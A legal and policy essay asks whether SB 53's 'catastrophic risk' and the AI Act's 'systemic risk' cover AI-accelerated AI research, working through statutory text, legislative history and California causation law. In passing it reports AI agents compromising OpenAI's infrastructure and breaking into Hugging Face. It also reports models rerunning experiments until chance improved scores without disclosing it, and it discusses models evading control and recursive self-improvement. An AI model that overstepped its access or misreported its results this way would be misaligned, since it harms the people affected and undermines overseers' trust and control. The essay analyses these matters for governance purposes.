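# Whether legal definitions of catastrophic and systemic AI risk cover automated AI research

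## Automated AI research, and the difference between a hazard, a risk and a harm

Automated AI research is the use of AI models to do some or all of the work of designing, training, testing or improving AI models. AI companies now give a growing share of this work to their own models. A California statute, SB 53, and the European Union's AI Act both require these companies to look for large-scale dangers in what they build, and a code of practice spells out the duties under the AI Act. Both laws define the dangers they cover, but neither definition mentions the speed of research. It is a matter of interpretation whether the definitions cover a model that makes AI research much faster, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

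### How far automation has come

The research group Epoch AI has sorted the work of building a frontier model into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and has rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current models automate it. The categories run from deciding what to work on, through writing code and running experiments, to reporting the results. Models have advanced very unevenly across these categories.

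OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, is the fullest account from inside a company. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour (an agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor). Before June, agent time had been less than human time. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, however, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

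Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, similarly reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that AI made them about four times as productive, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high. All of these figures come from companies with an interest in how their progress is seen, and they mostly measure effort and output. OpenAI concedes that the overall pace of progress probably lags behind its metrics.

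Outside researchers have tested whether a model can do the harder task of carrying a research project from start to finish. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing time for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering, including debugging their machines and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete manuscripts. Both manuscripts failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts,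 the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction. Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the manuscripts, though a repeat of one experiment with a different model failed in much the same way.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, set a more measurable problem. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each and told them to invent a better way of improving a model after its main training. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But Sol's method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% once Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and excluded the illegitimate part of the gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both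 models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither write-up made that clear, so a human would have to check everything. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, which was probably in their training data.

These tests limit what can be claimed about full automation as of the summer's models, but they provide much less evidence about speed. A model that cannot choose a good research question may still do most of the work once a person has chosen one, and gains on tasks with a fixed goal have been very large. Anthropic gives each new model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster. Its best model achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speed-up by April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic argues that most progress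 in AI comes from incremental work of this sort. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-specified measures. This question is important, but nobody outside the companies has the data to settle it.

There is also a limit to how much partial automation can speed up research, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If models do a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. With 80% of the work going ten times faster, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster, and it can never go more than five times faster, however fast the models do their 80%. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

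### Why speed itself worries people

The most obvious worry is that automating AI research could lead sooner to abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological misuse, and that AI could advance faster than people can measure its capabilities, assess its risks and test safeguards. The British government's AI Security Institute warned of both in its *Technical primer* of November 2026.

Suppose a developer trains a new model every six months and needs two months to test each one. If its research becomes four times faster but its testing does not, it will produce a new model every six weeks, before it has finished testing the last one. The developer must then either hold each new model until it has been tested or use a model it has not finished testing to build the next one.

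Repairs take calendar time as well. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service that its training depended on, brought it back with tighter restrictions, and stopped one form of training on its latest models for two weeks. That is a short interruption at the present pace of research. If research moved four times as fast, the same pause would mean forgoing four times as much of it, and the pressure to skip the pause would grow accordingly.

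A further worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a more capable one, which then does the same. Some writers use the term only for the point at which no human takes part. Anthropic says that the rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts doubt that alignment work, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values, would keep up with this process. OpenAI says that it does not yet know how to take the process to its end safely.

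The same tools could also speed up safety work, which is one of the reasons OpenAI gives for building them. Anthropic found some evidence for this when it gave its agents an AI safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours of work. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. How far automation will go remains in dispute. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which came out of an expert workshop that the Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025, records both consensus and disagreement on the point.

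### Hazard, risk and harm

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk, which are often used interchangeably in ordinary speech. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *risk* is the combination of the probability and severity of that harm.

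A pan of boiling water on a stove is a hazard. The risk is close to nil in an empty kitchen, but it is high if the handle points outwards and a toddler is in the room, even though the water is no hotter. The harm is the scald, which doesn't happen on most days.

The AI Act uses the engineers' notion of risk. Point 2 of its definitions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk in nearly the same words as the Guide, as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The list has 68 entries but defines neither "hazard" nor "harm". The article also doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. People often multiply them, so one chance in a hundred of losing €10,000 and one chance in ten thousand of losing €1 million both come to €100. A law about catastrophes deals with losses so large that even a small probability of them matters.

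Faster research is not itself a harm, because finishing an experiment early does not injure anyone. It may well be a hazard, if having less time for testing is a potential source of harm. But under the wording of Article 3(2), it is a risk only once someone identifies a harm that might follow from it, because the article defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A rule that lists hazards can therefore name fast research directly, while a rule based on risk or harm can cover it only through a harm it might later cause.

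### The two sets of rules

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. As the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains, it binds developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and it treats developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue as "large". Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties, some of which fall only on the large developers:

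- to publish a safety framework, a document on how the developer assesses and limits severe risks;
- to post a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties;
- to send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
- to report critical safety incidents.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that California's SB 53 also requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from their own use of models inside the company. Automated AI research is a use of this kind. The statute is mainly meant to produce information. In its opening findings, the legislators gave greater transparency as their aim and left part of the public's safety to the developers' own care (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put the law into practice, lists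 recursive self-improvement among the challenges California has yet to respond to.

The AI Act is broader, covering everything from chatbots to medical devices. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, it entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules on general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Those rules bind providers, the companies that develop such models and place them on the EU market, wherever they are based. Providers whose models carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, must also assess and reduce that risk. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice of July 2025 use it to show that they comply with the Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk and, as Pistillo notes, includes the ability to automate AI research among its sources. Pistillo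 also treats it as an open question whether the Act covers internal use of models at all.

The main safety duties in California and Europe depend on a defined term. A large developer in California has to assess "catastrophic risk", and a provider in Europe has to assess "systemic risk". If the term covers faster research, the company has to examine the speed-up and explain how it limits the danger, and in California it has to send its assessment to the state. Otherwise, the company may quadruple the pace of its research without having to assess the effects.

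### The test case: acceleration alone

To find out what a definition covers, we can apply it to a case with no obvious harms. Suppose that the developer with the six-month cycle has its best model do most of its research. In six months the company completes research that would have taken its staff two years. The model works only inside the company. Nobody is injured and no property is damaged. The model keeps to its permissions and does not try to evade its supervisors. At the end the company has a much stronger successor model, which it has not released.

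The figures are illustrative. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports a fourfold speed-up of its research as a whole. Anthropic's staff did estimate a fourfold increase, but in their personal output. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold overall gain would require models to take over more than three quarters of the work, however fast they did it. A twofold gain would pose the same legal problem. In either case, the only results so far are faster research and a stronger model, and any harm lies in what that model, or somebody using it, might do afterwards.

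## Catastrophic risk in California's SB 53

The definition of "catastrophic risk" is in section 22757.11(c) of California's Business and Professions Code, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added to the code. A catastrophic risk exists only when all of these conditions hold:

- **Activity:** a frontier developer develops, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model.
- **Risk:** there is a foreseeable and material risk that this activity will materially contribute to harm.
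- **Harm:** more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and loss exceed $1 billion.
- **Incident:** the harm arises from a single incident.
- **Conduct:** in that incident a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

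The definition covers future incidents, so it could apply to the test case even though no one has been hurt. That depends on whether the developer can foresee an incident that meets all of these conditions, and whether its fast research would contribute to that incident.

### Acceleration alone, condition by condition

The definition covers both the use and the development of a model. Automated AI research clearly involves both, because the developer uses its best model to do research and develops a successor. This is true even if customers never have access to the model. The statute has a separate word, "deploy", for making a model available to third parties, so "use" must include what a company does with its own model.

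It is less clear whether the risk is foreseeable and material. The speed-up is foreseeable, since OpenAI and Anthropic both try to measure their own. But the statute requires a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, and it doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material" or set a minimum probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a qualifying attack is presumably material and a one-in-a-billion chance presumably isn't, but it is unclear which probabilities in between would count.

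Industry groups complained about this before the bill passed. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the 2 September version, quotes the trade association Chamber of Progress calling the definition vague and open to subjective interpretation. In a later analysis by the Legislature, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), three other business groups objected to the bill's whistleblower protections, pointing out that people doing research and development may disagree significantly about what constitutes a risk. Their point applies at least as well to automated research, because even experts disagree about how far it will go.

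*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, treats "foreseeable and material" as a higher bar than a good-faith concern. That is a fair reading of the definition, but the statute requires less of employees than the commentary suggests. It protects certain safety staff who go to the authorities with "reasonable cause to believe" that a danger exists, and it requires large developers to accept anonymous internal reports that these staff make based on a good-faith belief.

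Harm is the first element of the definition that acceleration alone fails to meet, and it has fixed numerical thresholds. Twenty deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough, because the two are counted together and total 51 people. Forty casualties and $900 million in damage would meet neither threshold, however likely they were, and the statute does not combine casualties with damage.

"Property" includes intangible property, but if fast research made a rival's $2 billion of software worthless, that probably would not count as property damage, because losing to a better product is not normally damage to what one owns. Even if it did count, the remaining conditions would not be met.

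One of these is the single incident. Six months of research is not an incident in any ordinary sense. The statute doesn't define the word, so a lawyer could try to argue that one event, such as the training run that produced the successor model, was the incident. But the training run caused no casualties or losses, and the statute requires them to arise from the incident itself.

The list of conduct is the largest obstacle, because it does not include writing code, running experiments or training a model. A lack of human oversight counts under the definition only if the unsupervised model carries out a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes. A developer could therefore automate its research and let its agents run for weeks with nobody watching without meeting that condition. In the test case, the model also keeps to its permissions, so it is not evading control.

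The statute then excludes three kinds of risk:

- risk from information that people can find, in substantially similar form, somewhere other than in a foundation model (the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model);
- risk from lawful activity of the federal government;
- risk of harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

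Acceleration alone is already outside the definition, so none of the exclusions is needed to exclude it. The exclusion for other software could apply when a company's model helps to write its successor, since the successor is also software. But it protects the company only if the older model did not materially contribute to the harm, and in that case the main definition wouldn't apply either.

As written, the definition does not cover faster AI research alone. Faster research can be part of a catastrophic risk only if the developer can foresee it leading to a particular kind of incident, such as the successor model helping someone build a biological weapon. Whether using one model to build the next "materially contributes" to such an incident is a separate and harder question.

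The best case for a broader reading relies on two other passages of the act. One requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The other, in the opening findings, states a need to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks. The law does not serve this purpose very well if the biggest change in how that research is done can go unassessed. But liberal construction helps mainly with unclear words, such as "material" and "incident". A court could not use it to remove the requirement of casualties or property loss, and the finding is about risks and harms and does not mention speed.

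### Losses spread across an economy

The words "single incident" and "property" also exclude some very large harms. Suppose the developer releases its successor model and, over three years, thousands of companies use it for work they used to pay people to do. A hundred thousand people lose jobs that paid $60,000 a year, a total of $6 billion a year in wages. Investors sell shares in companies whose products the model can replace, and those companies lose $200 billion in market value.

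Both figures are far above $1 billion, but the market value doesn't count, because section 22757.16 provides that a loss in the value of equity is not damage to or loss of property. The wages probably don't count either, because pay that a worker might have earned next year is not obviously the worker's property. Until July 2025 the bill referred to "rights in money or property", and the words "rights in money" might have covered wages that an employer already owed, but were unlikely to cover future wages.

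Even if a court counted the lost wages as property, the losses would not arise from a single incident, because they come from thousands of separate decisions by different employers over three years. The model also does nothing on the list, since replacing an office worker is not theft.

Suppose instead that a frontier model, with no human supervising it, steals $1.2 billion from bank accounts in one night. This loss is less than a hundredth as large, but it is a loss of property caused by theft in a single incident. A foreseeable and material risk of such a theft is a catastrophic risk if the developer's own activity would materially contribute to the theft.

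The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its hearing on 11 September 2025, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), listed labour market disruption among the risks of frontier models and called the possible implications for labour displacement and inequality "profound". The definition of catastrophic risk in the same document does not include these harms. The committee's analysis for an earlier hearing, on 16 July, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), explained that the threshold was so high because the bill was meant to capture only the most dire situations.

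### How the definition changed

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from April, describes a measure to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. It had no safety frameworks or transparency reports, and its term was "critical risk". The legislature then changed the thresholds and the description of the event several times:

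| Version | Deaths or serious injuries | Financial loss | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | No general limit to one incident |
| SB 53, 27 March 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | No limit to one incident |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53, with the amendments of 16 July 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
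| SB 53, 5 September 2025 and as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident |

Some of the changes made the definition broader. In March it covered a developer's "development, storage, or deployment" of a model, but not its "use". This left it unclear whether a company that used a model only for its own research was engaged in development. By July the bill included "use", which removed the doubt. The required connection to the harm also became looser, from a risk that the activity "will result in" the harm to a risk that it will "materially contribute" to it. The threshold fell from 100 people to 50.

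Other changes narrowed the definition, and these matter more for automated research. Months of research by a team of AI agents could well be a "course of conduct", but it is not an incident. The July wording would still have required casualties or property loss, so it would not have covered acceleration alone, but it would have been easier to apply to a harm that built up over time.

The July version also defined a separate term, "dangerous capability", as a model's *capacity* to help with a weapon of mass destruction, conduct or assist in a cyberattack, commit serious crimes with limited human intervention, or evade control. Staff at the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that each of these had required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. AI research had also required such knowledge, but the definition did not include it.

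The amendments that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted for the July hearing attached duties directly to these capabilities. A large developer would have had to explain how it tested for a dangerous capability "resulting from the internal use" of its models, and to publish its assessments. Suppose the developer in the test case had found that its unreleased successor model could carry out cyberattacks. There is a good argument that this capability resulted from internal use, because the older model did most of the research. If so, the developer would have had to assess the capability without first showing that more than 50 people might die.

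A further July amendment required developers to report to the Attorney General when a model first reached a dangerous-capability or catastrophic-risk threshold in the developer's own safety protocol. If a company had chosen to include automated research among its catastrophic-risk thresholds, it would have had to report a model reaching that threshold even if nobody was harmed. Of the versions of SB 53 described here, this one came closest to covering acceleration alone.

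Both provisions were gone by 5 September. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the change as "collapsing" the definition of dangerous capabilities into that of catastrophic risk, one of several amendments made to meet opponents' concerns. The list now describes what a model does in a harmful incident, whereas the July list described what it was able to do. The cyberattack item also narrowed from "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" to a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, so it no longer covers an attack that a human hacker directs with a model's help.

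The legislature's reasons for choosing this wording are hard to establish. The San Francisco Public Press reports in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that Wiener could not recall the details of the late amendments when asked just after the bill passed. His office declined to name the people and organisations involved, and the legislative records the newspaper obtained were only letters to other committees. The committee analyses show no sign that anyone removed the July provisions to protect automated research.

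New York's legislature had by then passed a comparable bill, the RAISE Act. In July the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection judged that the two bills defined risks and critical incidents similarly. It listed differences on other matters, such as New York's requirement of independent audits and its deadline for reporting incidents, which was 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. None of these would affect whether a faster pace of research counts as a danger. The comparison is of limited use now because New York later amended its act.

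### Whether any version named AI research

The definitions of March, July and September 2025 do not mention AI research, and neither does the enacted one. The committee's July analysis does discuss the idea, as background to the bill. It notes that a sufficiently advanced AI could be given the task of "creating its own successor", and links this to a technological singularity, in which technological development becomes exponential and self-sustaining. The September analysis repeats the passage, also as background.

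The vetoed SB 1047 went further by addressing models that build other models. Under the bill, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training a "covered model", roughly one that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer's testing addressed the possibility of someone using the model to "create another covered model" in a way that might cause or materially enable a critical harm.

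An earlier wording was even broader. In the draft attached to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the clause concerned the creation of another model in a manner that might "generate hazardous capabilities". A developer would have had to consider whether its model could help produce a dangerous successor, even before working out what harm the successor might do, whereas the final wording again included the harm.

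SB 1047 contained two other provisions that could have affected automated research. The first required a developer to assess whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm before using it for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model". Using one model to design a different one appears to be such a purpose. If the risk of critical harm was unreasonable, the bill prohibited the use. The second provision, the definition of "critical harm", included other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity to those it listed, whereas SB 53's list is closed.

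SB 1047 did not treat the speed of AI development as a danger. A developer that described its tests and found no unreasonable risk of critical harm could have carried on at four times the pace. But the bill would have required the developer to consider, before training a model, what might go wrong if that model built another. SB 53 contains no such requirement.

### The duties that depend on the definition

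SB 53 regulates a large developer's internal use of its models only so far as that use involves catastrophic risk. Under section 22757.12(a), the developer's published safety framework must describe how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". Under paragraph (10), the framework must also describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Subdivision (d) requires the developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. A developer that uses its model for research and reasonably concludes that this creates no catastrophic risk does not have to report how much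 the model speeds up the research.

In July the bill required large developers to post their assessments of internal use on their websites. The September amendments replaced this with confidential summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. In a letter quoted in the Legislature's floor analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected that quarterly summaries were unnecessary and could expose sensitive information to criminals or foreign adversaries.

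The definition also limits the transparency reports that developers publish with new models. A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in these reports, but the developer in the test case does not have to publish one until it releases the successor model. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about risk likewise concerns catastrophic risk, although it separately forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaches these duties.

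The Labor Code's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a frontier developer's "foundation models" with no minimum amount of training compute. This could matter if automated research makes training more efficient. A successor model that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train would not be a frontier model under the main definition, however capable it was, unless it was a modified version of an earlier model whose training counted towards the total. An employee could still be protected for warning about it, but only if they were responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the warning concerned either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act.

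The legislature expected the computing threshold to become outdated. Every year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". One reason, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, is that more efficient training may reduce the computing power needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. The department could recommend a lower threshold in response, but the statute does not direct it to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

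## Material contribution: whether faster research counts through a later model's harm

Faster research falls within SB 53's definition only if the developer can foresee it leading to a particular kind of incident, and the likeliest way for that to happen is through the successor model. Call the model that does the research A, and the successor B. The strongest argument that using A creates a catastrophic risk has five premises:

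1. The developer uses A, a frontier model, for AI research.
2. This research helps to produce B, which is also a frontier model.
3. The developer can foresee that B might be involved in a listed incident that is large enough to count, such as a biological attack with mass casualties.
4. Using A to help produce B materially contributes to the harm that B is involved in.
5. The frontier model that the developer uses does not have to be the frontier model in the incident.

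If the premises hold and the risk is material, the developer has to address B's dangers when it assesses its internal use of A. The first premise only describes the test case, but the others are open to dispute. No court has ruled on the question, so the analysis below relies on the statute's wording and California's general law of causation.

### One model or two

The case for the fifth premise depends on the word "a". The definition concerns the risk that a developer's use of "a frontier model" will contribute to harm from an incident involving "a frontier model". Drafters normally use "the" or "that" to refer back to something already mentioned, and SB 53 does so a few lines later. It excludes harm that "a frontier model" causes in combination with other software if "the frontier model" did not materially contribute. The contrast suggests that the two models in the main definition can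 be different. The exclusion also implies that a model's contribution through other software, such as B, counts when it is material.

Other provisions link the risk to a single model. For example, a developer's transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risks "from the frontier model" it is releasing. A court could conclude that the legislators had one model in mind throughout and did not consider its successors.

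Awkwardly, the two-model reading might also require a company to assess the risk from a competitor's future product. Suppose a company sells access to A, and a rival uses it to build a model that later helps someone release a pathogen. The first company has deployed a frontier model, and the incident involves a frontier model. But the risk must be foreseeable and material, which would rule out most such cases, and the wording favours the two-model reading.

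### What counts as a contribution

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because SB 53 does not define "materially contribute". The nearest guide is California's law on civil claims for injury, which requires the injured person to show that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Under the standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a substantial factor must be "more than a remote or trivial factor" but need not be the only cause.

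Even a small contribution can be enough for liability. The Supreme Court of California's *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc* (1997) concerned a shipyard worker who had breathed asbestos from many companies' products and died of lung cancer. Nobody could show whose fibres had started the cancer. The court held that the family needed to prove only that the defendant's product was a substantial factor in contributing to his *risk* of cancer. Owens-Illinois was liable even though the jury had assigned it only 1.2% of the fault. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025) turns this rule into a jury instruction. The rule is the closest parallel to SB 53, which also concerns contributions to a risk. If A did most of the research behind B, its contribution to B was not trivial.

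But the general instruction has an optional last sentence, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. In the test case, A completes two years of research in six months. Suppose the company's staff would otherwise have built the same B eighteen months later, and B would have been just as likely to cause a catastrophe. Using A then changes only the timing of the catastrophe.

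Justice Werdegar considered the legal effect of timing in a separate opinion, joined by two other justices, in the Supreme Court of California's *State Dept. of State Hospitals v. Super. Ct* (2015). She cited an 1899 Pennsylvania case in which a tree fell on a speeding streetcar and injured its driver. His speed had put him under the tree when it fell, but the tree could as easily have hit a slow car. The speed was not a legal cause of the injury because it had not increased the risk of being hit by a tree.

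A fast streetcar is more likely to hit something because it takes longer to stop. On this approach, using model A to speed up research contributes to the harm from a later model B if B's early arrival makes a catastrophe more likely, but not if it only makes one happen sooner.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, give a reason to think it would be more likely. They describe an "adaptation lag", in which developers struggle to test and introduce new protections as fast as capabilities improve, and governments fail to notice threats in time to prepare. They call their accounts of how AI might rapidly improve itself speculative, but think the lag is arguably already a problem.

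The comparison with injury claims has limits, because SB 53 concerns harm that may never happen. An injury claimant has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused harm that has already happened, so a 1% chance that a company caused an injury would never be enough to win a lawsuit. A 1% chance of mass casualties could still be a material risk under SB 53.

Courts limit liability partly because, as the Supreme Court of California put it, the causes of an event "may be traced back to the dawn of humanity", and making everyone in the chain pay would be unjust. SB 53, by contrast, requires developers to assess and disclose risks, and penalizes them for failing to do so rather than for the catastrophe itself. There is therefore less reason to read "contribute" narrowly in SB 53. But developers have to know in advance what to assess, which favors a clear limit.

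### Foreseeing the harm, and the decisions in between

When A starts its research, B is at most a plan. The developer does not know how B will work or who might misuse it, but may not need to for the harm to count as foreseeable. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) quotes a ruling that only "the general character of the event or harm" must be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens. If A already gives some help with biological weapons, the developer can easily foresee that a stronger successor may give more. An ability that no model has yet shown is much harder to foresee.

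Foreseeability also changes as the work goes on. In the first month the developer can only extrapolate from earlier models, but by the fifth it may have tested a partly trained B. SB 53 does not set a date for judging what was foreseeable. A large developer's framework must cover reviewing its assessments before the developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that the statute does not define "extensively". The paper adds that quarterly summaries can miss changes that build up between reports. In the test case, each quarter would contain as much research as a year used to.

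California has argued that a developer should have foreseen harm from its internal work. In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI was using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and seeks to end a public nuisance.

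These are allegations, and they concern harm by the models under test, not by a successor. But the state might use similar evidence in a case about B. The complaint relies on what OpenAI knew of its models' abilities and on the warning signs it allegedly ignored or missed. For B, the equivalent would be test results from A and early versions of B.

Many human decisions come between A's research and a catastrophe. People choose which ideas to pursue, approve B's training, test B and decide who can use it, and then somebody may misuse it. The majority in *State Hospitals* found that a long series of decisions can make a causal claim too speculative. A state agency had assigned one evaluator instead of the required two to assess a sex offender before his release from prison, and he killed a girl four days after he got out. For him to stay confined, the second evaluator would have had to disagree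 with the first, and two more would have had to agree with the second. Then a government lawyer would have had to file a petition, a judge to find probable cause and a jury to commit him. The court held that the missing evaluation was not a legal cause of the girl's death.

This case would give a developer limited help. It involved hypothetical decisions by other people, whereas the developer itself fully intends to make most of the decisions between A and B. The court also declined to hold that an intervening decision always breaks the causal link.

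Misuse by an outsider would not necessarily break the causal chain either. Under the Judicial Council of California's instruction, the defendant has to prove, among other things, that the outsider's conduct was highly unusual and that the defendant had no reason to expect such wrongdoing. A developer that already tests its models for biological misuse would find this hard to prove.

The argument is consistent with the single-incident rule because only the harm has to arise from a single incident. A's contribution can be spread over six months of research. But the rule also means that the developer doesn't have to add up smaller harms. If B, with no human supervision, carried out a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold.

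### A numerical example

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose B has a 90% chance of existing within a year if the developer uses A for research, and a 30% chance if it does not. Suppose that B, once it exists, has a 1% chance of ever causing a listed catastrophe. The first row of the table gives the chance that B arrives within the year and goes on to cause a catastrophe. The other rows drop the one-year limit and assume that the developer will eventually build B whether or not it uses A.

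| Assumption | With A | Without A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a B that arrives within a year counts | 90% × 1% = 0.9% | 30% × 1% = 0.3% | 0.6 points |
| B arrives eventually and is equally dangerous either way | 1% | 1% | None |
| B arrives eventually, but hurried testing makes it more dangerous | 1.5% | 1% | 0.5 points |

In the first row, using A appears to triple the risk, largely because the count stops after a year and so misses a B that arrives in the second year and can do the same damage. The second row removes this effect, and the difference disappears. In the third row, the speed-up does make a catastrophe more likely.

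The difference in the third row is one chance in 200. If the catastrophe were a loss of $1 billion, the extra expected loss would be $5 million. A 1-in-200 chance of mass casualties would be hard to dismiss as immaterial. But the result depends heavily on how dangerous B is. If B's chance of causing a catastrophe were one in a million, and hurried testing again raised it by half, the difference would be one in two million.

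The answer also depends on what "contribute" means. If A contributes by having had a large part in making B, the risk to consider is the full 1.5% in the third row, and 1% even in the second row, where speed does no harm. If A contributes only when it makes a difference to the risk, the figures are 0.5% for the third row and zero for the second. For a model as dangerous as this B, the meaning of "contribute" therefore matters more than exactly how large a risk must be to count as material.

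In practice, the developer would supply the estimates itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that the bill set no particular standards for developers' disclosures. A developer that reasonably believed its testing would keep pace could estimate the difference as zero.

### Whether the development of B is already covered

A developer could accept most of this and still object that the argument is redundant. The definition covers the "development" of a frontier model as well as its use, so if B is dangerous, the risk from developing B already counts. B's abilities are the same whether people or A did the research, and whether it took six months or two years. Including B's dangers in an assessment of A would cover the same risk twice, and the earlier assessment would be mostly guesswork. The argument also has no obvious stopping point, since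 an older model probably helped build A.

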